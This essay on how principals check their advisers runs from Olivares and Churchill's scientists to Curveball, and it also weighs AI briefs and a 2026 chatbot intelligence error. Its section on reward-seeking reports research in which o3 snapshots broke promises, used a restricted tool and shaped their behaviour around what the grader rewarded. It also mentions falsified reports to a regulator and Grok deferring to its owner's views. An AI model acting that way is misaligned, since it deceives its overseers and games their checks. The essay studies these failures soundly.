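Burke describes how Philip gradually changed over those years from a sportsman into a bureaucrat, and how his relationship with Olivares grew from that of pupil and master into a "genuine partnership". The other reviewer thought that after years of working beside Olivares, the king could scarcely imagine ruling alone. Both may be right, because working through state papers with an expert teaches a person a great deal but can also leave them unwilling to read the papers alone.

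### Graicunas's formula

Management writers later gave a name to one part of Olivares's difficulty. Span of control is the number of people or matters that one person can supervise effectively. Gulick and Urwick (1937), in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, reprinted an essay by the consultant V. A. Graicunas, who warned that too many subordinates under one superior are among the surest sources of delay and confusion. He tried to show why with arithmetic. A superior with n subordinates has

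n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

possible relationships to keep in mind. The total has three parts:

- **Single relationships**, between the superior and each subordinate: n.
- **Group relationships**, between the superior and one subordinate while some or all of the others are present: n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). Talking to Ana in front of Luis counts separately from talking to Luis in front of Ana.
- **Cross relationships**, between the subordinates themselves: n(n − 1). Ana's dealings with Luis and his with her count as two.

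With five subordinates, the parts are 5, 75 and 20, which add up to 100. A sixth subordinate more than doubles the total, to 222.

Graicunas's formula counts every combination that could occur, though most never do. It gives a daily quarrel between two generals the same weight as a meeting that never happens. If the heads of a dozen Spanish councils had all reported to Olivares, the total would have been 24,708, but he would not have had to deal with that many. His workload depended on how often people needed him, how hard their questions were and how much one council's business affected another's. Six clerks who do the same routine job are less work to supervise than two commanders who need the same army. Graicunas was still right that the work of coordination can grow much faster than the number of people involved.

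### From the adviser's limit to the principal's

Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, described the general problem in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon concluded that adding a computer to an organisation saves attention only if the computer takes in more of what people would otherwise have to read than it gives them to read.

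By that standard, an AI that turns a roomful of documents into a ten-page brief is a great success. Olivares would have been glad of one, and the monarchy might have been better governed. The AI removes the limit on how much an adviser can read, but the brief still goes to a person, who can check no more source material than before. Suppose a principal can check 30 pages of source material a day. If a human adviser has read 600 pages for a decision, the principal can check 5 per cent of them in a day and all of them in 20 days. If an AI has read a million pages, the principal can check 0.003 per cent of them in a day, and checking them all would take 91 years.

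A good reply is that the principal can ask the AI which page supports any statement in the brief and then read that page, instead of checking pages at random. If the brief makes forty claims and cites one page for each, the principal can check thirty of them in a day, however many pages the AI has read. The AI can also answer questions about any of those pages at any hour, which no minister could do. And the principal can set a second system to check the first, though how much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

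Random checks also reveal more than one might expect from a sample of 0.003 per cent. If the AI has misread one page in ten, the chance that 30 randomly chosen pages include none of the misread ones is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. A single day's checking will therefore almost certainly reveal the problem, whether the AI has read 600 pages or a million.

The percentage of pages checked matters when the decision depends on one page that the brief leaves out. A random check of 30 pages has a 5 per cent chance of finding that page among 600, and 3 chances in 100,000 of finding it among a million. Asking for the source of each claim does not help, because no claim cites the missing page. The principal can ask the AI what it left out, but has to rely on the same system's judgement of what was worth mentioning. A second system told to look only for omissions is more promising, but someone still has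 to read what it finds. If it flags 500 pages, the principal again lacks the attention to read them all.

### What an AI can read

The AI also has limits, though they are much wider than a person's. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. If a page contains 700 tokens and the price is $2 per million tokens, reading a million pages once costs $1,400. That is cheap for a ministry, but it would have to pay again each time a new question required a fresh reading.

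A harder limit is how much a model can take in at one time. A model that can hold a million tokens has room for about 1,400 of these pages, so it has to process a million pages in about 700 batches and combine the results. It may miss a connection between a page in the third batch and one in the six-hundredth if neither looked important enough to note.

Length can cause errors even within a single batch. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid one relevant sentence in a text and asked a question that shared few words with it. For example, the text might say that a character lives next to the Semperoper, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden, where that opera house stands. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent correctly when the text was short and 69.7 per cent when it was 32,000 tokens long. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these figures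 are a poor guide to current systems. This type of error is still worth testing for, because letters to a government often describe a problem without using the department's name for it.

### How many officials use AI, and how often people check

Large numbers of officials now have such tools. In a trial that the British government reported on in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for three months and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that began with Google's Gemini, and offered access to about three million military and civilian staff, many of whom may seldom use it. The number who rely on AI for advice is harder to find, partly because some employers, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, do not keep count.

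Most of the evidence on checking comes from outside government, and it suggests that people do not check much. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. Many of these searches were presumably for trivial facts, such as the height of a mountain, which people have little reason to check.

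Even at work, where people ought to check more carefully, 66 per cent of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure comes from *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by Gillespie and colleagues (2025). The survey question does not show how often they did so, or whether anything important depended on it. Some may have had good reason to trust the output after checking many earlier answers. Aghion and Tirole's model also predicts this kind of unchecked reliance when an adviser is usually right.

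The stakes are higher with the British Home Office's asylum summaries, of which its experts checked 0.3 per cent. If that sample was random and large enough, it could give a reasonable estimate of how often the summaries are wrong, but it does very little for an applicant whose summary leaves out the fact that matters. For the other 99.7 per cent, the only safeguard is a caseworker who finds time to read the original interview.

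## Lindemann, Tizard and Churchill: rivalry, reputation and ambition as checks

A principal who cannot check an adviser's work can ask a rival adviser to do it. In the spring of 1942, Winston Churchill's friend and scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell from 1941), estimated how much damage British bombers could do to German cities. Two well-qualified rivals, both leading scientists, checked the estimate and thought it several times too high, but Churchill's government continued the bombing.

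Churchill was in a poor position to judge between them. He was keen on science but had little grasp of it, and he had twice failed the entrance examination for the Sandhurst military academy because his mathematics was weak, according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*. Cherwell also ran the prime minister's Statistical Section, so he was usually the one explaining figures to Churchill.

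### Cherwell's estimate

Cherwell's paper of 30 March 1942 used simple multiplication to estimate how many Germans bombing could drive from their homes. It assumed that British factories would produce about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and that each would drop about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime. If half of those bombs fell on the built-up parts of 58 large German towns, that would be 200,000 tons. Surveys of bombed British cities suggested that each ton drove 100 to 200 people from their homes, so 200,000 tons could displace 20 to 40 million. About 22 million people lived in the 58 towns. Cherwell had little doubt that losing their homes would break the Germans' spirit.

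Henry Tizard, who had chaired the committee that brought radar into Britain's air defences, objected, as did Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised the Royal Navy. The novelist C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in *Science and Government* (1961). Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* quotes Snow's account of a claim that bombers could destroy half the houses in every German town of 50,000 people or more. Tizard thought this estimate was five times too high, and Blackett, working independently, thought it was six times too high. Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, which retells Snow's story, adds that the bombing survey after the war put the error at ten times.

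Two estimates can differ by that much without an arithmetic error in either, so Churchill could have checked all of Cherwell's sums and found nothing wrong. Suppose the factories deliver 70 per cent of the bombers, each drops half its expected load before the deadline, and a quarter of the bombs hit built-up areas instead of half. Each change is moderate, but 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.175, which makes the original estimate nearly six times too high.

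### Corrections to Snow

Snow misreports Cherwell's estimate, which was about people in 58 large towns, not half the houses in every town of more than 50,000 people. The policy was also older than the paper. According to an official history published by the Government of Canada, 234 aircraft attacked the old port of Lübeck on the night of 28 March 1942, under a directive from February.

Others also shared Cherwell's optimism. J. W. Baker's Air Ministry minute of 2 April 1942 compares his estimate of the bombs needed for decisive damage with one by Arthur Tedder, a senior air force commander. Baker found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. In his minute to Cherwell of 20 April, Tizard complained that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. This objection to the timetable is milder than readers of Snow would expect.

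Cherwell's de facto power over the decision was therefore probably smaller than Snow believed, much as Olivares had less to do with the Dutch war than Marañón thought. The paper still mattered, because other commanders wanted the bombers' resources for their own services, and the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, and the head of the air force, Charles Portal, were delighted to have a scientist's figures on their side.

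### Why the better figures lost

No gatekeeper silenced Tizard and Blackett the way Wei had tried to silence his critics. Langworth, who defends Cherwell in *Frederick Lindemann*, points out that Cherwell himself had brought several of his critics, including Tizard, to Churchill's attention.

But better figures help a principal only if he can tell that they are better. Churchill's distinguished scientists disagreed about assumptions, and if he judged them by their records, Tizard's was mixed. In June 1940 Tizard had doubted that German bombers were steering by radio beams, while Cherwell had come round to the correct view that they were. Cherwell had also arranged the Butt Report of August 1941, which studied photographs taken during raids and found that only about one in three of the aircraft credited with attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Because he had exposed the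 bombers' failures, Cherwell must have seemed credible when he argued in their favour.

People could also read the same evidence in opposite ways. J. D. Bernal's 1961 letter to *The Times* is about a careful survey of casualties and morale in Birmingham, where bombing had done little harm to morale or production. This might suggest that bombing cities does not work, but Cherwell took it to mean that German cities needed much heavier bombing.

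The government asked John Singleton, a High Court judge, to review the disputed evidence. He reported in May 1942 that if Russia held out on land, he doubted Germany could stand another 12 or 18 months of heavier bombing. His conclusion depended on a campaign in Russia that no expert in London could forecast.

Churchill probably wanted the higher estimate to be true as well. Britain had few other ways of attacking Germany in 1942, and Tizard and Blackett were offering him better protection for shipping.

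### Reputation and the next job

An adviser who makes a bad mistake should at least miss out on the next job. Economists use the term "career concerns" for an adviser's interest in future posts and reputation. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982) gives the standard model. An employer sees only a manager's results, which depend on ability, effort and luck. Good results this year raise the employer's opinion of the manager's ability, and with it next year's pay, so the manager works hard even without a bonus. The employer expects this effort and allows for it when judging results, so a manager who slacked would look less able than they are. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when each result changes the employer's opinion most.

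The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose an adviser can gain 3 now by lying, the principal discovers half of all such lies, and an adviser who is caught loses future work worth 9. The expected loss from lying is 4.5, so the adviser does better by being honest. In the adviser's last year there is no future work to lose, and lying gains the full 3. Deterrence can also fail earlier, if the remaining work is worth less than 6.

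For reputation to act as a check, whoever hires the adviser also has to care when bad advice is discovered. Churchill brought Cherwell back into the government when he returned to office in 1951, despite what the bombing survey had found. There is no good reason to think Cherwell had lied. Fear for his reputation might have made him recheck his assumptions, but it could not deter a mistake he did not know he was making.

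Ambition can also distort advice. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast considers a manager who can judge a subordinate's report only by comparing it with his own view. If a scientist estimates from his evidence that wrecking a factory takes 100 tons of bombs, but thinks the minister expects 60, a report of 80 will make him look more competent than a report of 100. Larger rewards for good reports lead subordinates to gather more evidence, but also to shade their reports further toward what the manager expects. An employer who wants honest reports may therefore do better to offer smaller rewards.

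Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that even an adviser who wants only good decisions may lie. Suppose half of all advisers are secretly biased and always recommend bombing, while the honest half recommend it only when the evidence supports it, which is half the time. A minister who hears a recommendation to bomb should put the chance that the adviser is biased at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. A recommendation against bombing proves that the adviser is honest. Honest advisers who want the minister to listen to them next year therefore have a reason to recommend against bombing even when the evidence favours it. Morris finds that if they care enough about this, the minister learns nothing from their advice now.

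### Reward-seeking in AI models

An AI has no next job, so it lacks both the deterrent and the reasons for shading the truth that Prendergast and Morris describe. But its training can produce similar incentives. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. A career-minded official might behave well for much the same reason.

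The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore set up a conflict between the grader's rewards and the developers' wishes. They took snapshots from several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

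If a model writes in a style 80 per cent of the time when the grader likes it and 30 per cent of the time when the users like it, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers needed both preferences in the documents because, in their early trials, a model that learned only the grader's taste might have adopted it on the assumption that users shared it.

The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the researchers set users against developers instead, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. They then ran the experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

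| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Reward-seeking therefore gives people some influence over a model, as ambition does over a human adviser, and that influence may fail in similar circumstances. An adviser in their last year has nothing to fear from being caught, and a reward-seeking model that concludes nobody is grading it may have no reason to stay honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account, reports that the pattern also appeared in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

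The method passed some reasonable checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. A version trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

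None of this involved advising a minister, and the snapshots of o3 were not the product the public used. The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Developers can also train for honesty directly. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on traits such as truthfulness into a model's training, the model became measurably more truthful and did better on tests of deception. That is encouraging, though a capable reward-seeker would also do well on any such tests it recognised.

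### Why varied training may matter

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Their framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

Training can spread a trait that the grader never scores. If a fifth of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader, and those attempts average 0.6 points against 0.5 for the rest, then weighting attempts by their scores raises the share that involve such thinking to 23 per cent after one round and, if the advantage stays the same, to 61 per cent after ten. Real training is messier, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the Price equation from evolutionary biology tracked such changes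 very well in small language models. It also notes that a trait that never appears in any attempt cannot spread, however useful it would be.

Variety matters because an AI can practice a task-specific trick on only one kind of task. If a million attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the AI gets 100,000 attempts to develop each trick, but if they are spread over 10,000 kinds, it gets only 100. In both cases, it can practice asking what the grader wants on all million attempts. *Physics of RL* reached a similar prediction from a simpler model. It assumes that reward-seeking improves scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. Its equations also make the large simplification of treating each attempt as either reward-seeking or not.

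A general-purpose adviser needs varied training, so this prediction is a worry for anyone building one. But by the same logic, varied training favours every habit that helps across many tasks, including arithmetic and careful reading. Whether it favours honesty depends on how often the graders can recognise a false answer.

### The provider's interests

A provider's aims are easier to find out than what a model has learned. A company publishes its prices, names its owners and lobbies in ways that journalists can follow. It also has a reputation to lose, so Holmström's reasoning applies to it better than to the software. Unlike a person about to retire, a company usually expects to be selling next year, which gives it a continuing reason to protect its reputation.

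Having many customers can strengthen this check. If a provider tilts its advice to 100 governments in the same way, and each has a 1 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 63 per cent. Cherwell had to convince only one prime minister. The calculation assumes that the governments check separately and that one that noticed would speak up. Having many customers also doesn't protect against a tilt aimed at a single ministry, which would still have a 99 per cent chance of passing unnoticed. The provider's commercial interest may also encourage sycophancy.

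Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, and which President Trump has consulted, shows how quickly a provider can alter every copy. A chatbot follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the provider places before each conversation. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's prompt so that it told the chatbot to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Fortune (2025) quotes the new wording and cites the programmer Lucas Hansen, who explained that such a change can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. The prompt also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

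The company blamed a different change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to the company, an update late on 7 July accidentally brought old instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours. Either way, a single change by the provider affected replies to everyone who used Grok on X. Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to many posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that the company said someone had modified the prompt against its policies.

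People noticed these episodes quickly because Grok posts in public, where thousands of people can compare its replies. A minister's conversations are private, and a slight bias on one subject is much harder to notice than praise for Hitler. Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders, but if xAI's account of July is right, Grok was also following instructions that its developers had meant to retire.

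Sometimes a model looks for its owner's views without the provider having to edit anything. On contentious questions, Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before it answered, although its prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides. It did not search for his opinions when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* presents the programmer Simon Willison's explanation as the most likely one, which is that the model can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Prendergast's yes-man also guesses at the boss's opinion, but for a reward.

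### Human advisers as rivals of an AI

Human advisers can still challenge an AI's advice as Tizard challenged Cherwell's. Tizard had to wait for Cherwell's paper, but a civil servant can often put the minister's question to the same chatbot in advance and prepare a reply.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who does this. The decision-maker starts with a guess of her own, hears the adviser's figure and may also consult an AI. She then takes an average, weighted by how much she trusts each source. The adviser can predict what the AI will say but does not know whether she will ask it. If the AI's figure differs from the one the adviser wants her to reach, the adviser does best to exaggerate in the opposite direction. Multiplying that difference by Δ gives the size of the exaggeration:

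Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Here p is the chance that she consults the AI, a is her trust in the adviser relative to her own guess, and t is her trust in the AI relative to the adviser and her own guess combined. The adviser also corrects for any error in her own guess.

Suppose a flood barrier will cost £100 million. The minister has correctly guessed £100 million, but the AI says £80 million. She trusts the adviser as much as herself and the AI twice as much, and she consults the AI half the time. Both a and t are therefore 1, and Δ is 0.4. If the adviser gives the true figure, she settles on £100 million when she has not consulted the AI and £90 million when she has. The adviser's best answer in the model is £108 million, which leads her to £104 million or £92 million. Her average squared error falls from 50 to 40, but her estimate is now £4 million too high even when she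 has not consulted the AI.

If the adviser knows that the minister always consults the AI, the best answer is £140 million, and she arrives at exactly £100 million after hearing two bad estimates. By the same arithmetic, Tizard might have done better to give Churchill a figure that was too low. The exaggeration shrinks again when the minister trusts the AI so completely that the adviser cannot change her mind.

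Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants. When people saw recommendations from two AI sources, they gave weight to both but kept about a third on their own first guess. A simple version of the exaggeration strategy reduced the average error but did not remove it. The model assumes that the decision-maker takes advice at face value, but a minister who learned that her officials were inflating their figures would discount them. The formula's target can also be whatever the adviser wants, so it works equally well for an official protecting a budget.

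The model leaves out another option for an honest rival. If the adviser can show the minister that the AI's estimate omits the cost of the pumps, she can disregard the £80 million, and the adviser can simply tell her £100 million. This works only if she can follow the explanation, and Churchill had difficulty following Tizard's figures.

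## Curveball and the Chinese cargo ship: independent sources in intelligence work

A principal who cannot follow the experts' reasoning, as Churchill could not always follow Tizard's, can still ask how many sources support a claim. Intelligence agencies ask this constantly because they can rarely inspect a foreign weapons plant. They want corroboration, which is support from a source that did not get the claim from the first one. In 2002 American agencies thought they had corroborated a claim about Iraq that came almost entirely from one man. In 2026, according to CNN, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

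### One informant in Germany

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom intelligence officers knew by the code name Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had helped build truck-mounted laboratories for making biological weapons. He described the equipment in detail, along with an accident in 1998 that he said had killed twelve technicians. His story was plausible because Iraq had admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons, and mobile factories would explain why nobody had found one since.

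Only the BND could question Curveball. It told the Americans that he disliked them and spoke no English. It sent summaries of its interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated them in Washington. Only one American official is known to have met Curveball before the war, for a blood test in May 2000. The official thought Curveball had a hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English.

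The DIA issued almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. An analyst who searched the files for mobile laboratories would have found many reports, all from one man talking to one foreign intelligence service. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for the president and Congress, that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated the claim to the United Nations Security Council and cited four human sources.

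The other three sources together added much less support than three reliable sources would have, and none was nearly as detailed as Curveball. One was a defector supplied by an Iraqi exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and people kept using it. Another gave only one report on the subject and retracted it after the war.

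In the autumn of 2002 a BND official warned Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, that Curveball might be making things up. Drumheller's officers took this seriously, but the CIA's weapons analysts defended Curveball. Drumheller later said that he had passed the warning to the head of the CIA, George Tenet, who denied receiving it. Satellite photographs also showed a wall where Curveball had described trucks driving in and out, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive them.

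President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported in March 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on mobile laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. The DIA had not tried to check whether he was reliable, and had seen its role as passing on another service's reports. Analysts had trusted him partly because he told them what they already believed. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but accepted that their working climate did not encourage scepticism.

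CIA officers first questioned Curveball themselves in March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the contradictions in his story, and the agency withdrew his reports. Investigators had learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the trucks. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam's government.

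### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when a claim from one source arrives by several routes and so appears to come from several sources. For example, a defector tells service A, which tells services B and C. An analyst in a fourth country then receives the story from all three and concludes that three services have confirmed it. In 2004 an Israeli parliamentary inquiry into pre-war intelligence on Iraq described this kind of feedback between Israeli and foreign intelligence services.

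Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the mobile laboratories exist. An informant would report them 80 per cent of the time if they exist and 20 per cent of the time if they do not. One such report raises the analyst's estimate to 50 per cent. Four such reports from independent informants raise it to 98 per cent. If all four reports come from the same informant, the correct figure is still 50 per cent, however many agencies passed them on.

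Powell's four sources were four different people, so counting people would not have exposed the problem. Informants who have never met can still tell similar lies if they have similar reasons. For example, an asylum seeker and an exile group may both gain from telling Western governments that Saddam has terrible weapons.

A source's story can also affect how people interpret physical evidence. Shortly after the invasion, American and Kurdish forces found two trailers full of tanks and pipes. In May 2003 the CIA and DIA judged that they were biological weapons plants, partly because they resembled what Curveball had described. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for the weapons, later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons.

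### Directives 203 and 206

Congress reorganised American intelligence in 2004 and created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies. The office first issued its rules for analysis in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, includes nine standards for how analysts should present their work. Directive 206 covers sourcing in more detail. An analyst who follows both goes through roughly these steps:

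1. **Cite the evidence.** Directive 206 requires references to the reports and other information behind the main judgements.
2. **Describe each source.** The description covers what could affect the source's credibility, such as its access to the facts, motives, possible bias and age, and whether anybody has validated it.
3. **Sum up the sources together.** The rules strongly encourage a short statement of how good the evidence is as a whole and which sources matter most.
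4. **Separate information from judgement.** Readers should be able to see what a source reported, what the analyst assumed and what the analyst concluded.
5. **State the uncertainty.** Words for likelihood have fixed meanings: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. The analyst must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood.
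6. **Consider alternatives.** The analyst assesses other plausible explanations and says what new evidence would make them more likely.
7. **Report changes and disagreements.** The analyst explains how the judgement differs from earlier ones. If two agencies differ significantly, the customer should hear about it.

Steps 2 and 3 would have helped most in 2002. Powell would have learned more from a summary saying that the claim depended on one asylum seeker, whom no American had interviewed and nobody had validated, than he did from the count of four sources. But the rules govern what analysts write about a source, and an analyst who wrongly believes a source is sound can follow them all. Each agency must also review samples of its work against the standards, and an independent official, the analytic ombuds, hears complaints about bias.

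Even before the directives, American agencies explained their dissents in notes to joint estimates. In the estimate of October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Air Force doubted that Iraq's new drones were meant to spread biological weapons. Both dissents have held up well. No agency dissented on the mobile laboratories. Drumheller's officers and the BND had the best reasons for doubt, but neither had a place to record a dissent.

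A dissent note also needs an author who feels safe writing it. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American intelligence officers are learning from firings and lost security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent.

### Team B and the devil's advocates

Competitive analysis means giving the same question to separate teams and comparing their answers. The best-known American attempt took place in 1976. Critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet Union, and their criticism had some basis, since the intelligence agencies had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s. CIA director George H. W. Bush let three panels of outsiders study the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B.

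Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It predicted that they might have 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean such a system was already in service. The analysts who explained away the wall in Iraq also treated evidence against their theory as a sign of deception.

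Pipes defended the exercise by saying that it was about intentions and that the CIA had wrongly assumed Soviet generals thought about nuclear war as Americans did. That was a fair question to raise, but the organisers had deliberately chosen panel members who took a darker view than the CIA. The competition was therefore likely to push estimates of the Soviet threat upward, and it did so when they were already too high. A later CIA review found that the agencies' own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how quickly Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. If one team guesses 300 bombers and another guesses 500 when the true number is 235, a principal who averages the two gets 400, which is less accurate than the first team's guess.

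Israel tried a permanent version after its military intelligence directorate failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. There had been many warning signs, but the directorate's analysts held to a theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had certain weapons. After an official inquiry, the directorate set up a small unit, often called the devil's advocate, to argue against its conclusions. The unit's experienced officers write papers defending the opposite view and can send them directly to the head of the directorate and to senior decision-makers. This avoids Yang Lian's problem at the Ming court, because the analysts being criticized do not control who reads the criticism.

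The unit did not prevent Israeli intelligence from overestimating Iraq's weapons in 2003 or being surprised by Hamas in October 2023. These failures do not show that the unit is useless, because nobody has counted the mistakes it prevented. But colleagues can easily discount someone whose job is to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more original thinking in a group than people assigned to play devil's advocate.

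*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) provides better evidence on accuracy, from an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts. Half the analysts had learned a standard technique in which they score each piece of evidence against several competing hypotheses. The other half used whatever method they liked, and were slightly more accurate. The average error fell by 61 per cent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts.

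The task was artificial and the sample small, but the experiment fits the history. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, because some of them cancel out. Team B had the CIA's evidence and a leaning of its own, so it could offer a new interpretation but no new facts. A Team B with its own informants in Moscow might have been more useful. For the same reason, a second AI that reads the same file as the first can catch a misreading of the file but not a lie in it.

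### The Chinese cargo ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed people familiar with it. The episode took place in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells CNN's account, the intelligence had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the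 answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and two described aircraft already in the air, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not find out what it was carrying.

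The coverage is a small example of circular reporting. Newspapers in several countries ran the story within days, all repeating CNN's four sources. Some details also changed. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with discovering the use of AI, whereas CNN credits officials. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst in its summary and to the chatbot in its text.

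Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then called for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Their letter cites public reports, so it adds political weight but no corroboration. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Four sources with access to the facts are decent evidence, especially since CNN separates what each group of them said, but an official investigation could still change this account.

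### The check that worked and the checks that failed

If CNN's account is right, officials caught the mistake about the ship in an old way, by comparing the report with the original intelligence before doing something dangerous. Nobody in Washington could do this with Curveball in 2002, because the BND would not let Americans interview him. The Americans had the evidence about the ship, so they could find the mistake quickly once they looked.

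Several earlier checks had failed. The analyst did not notice that the chatbot's answer was wrong, and neither did anyone else who handled the report before the military acted on it. The people preparing the operation apparently did not know that AI had produced the central claim until they investigated.

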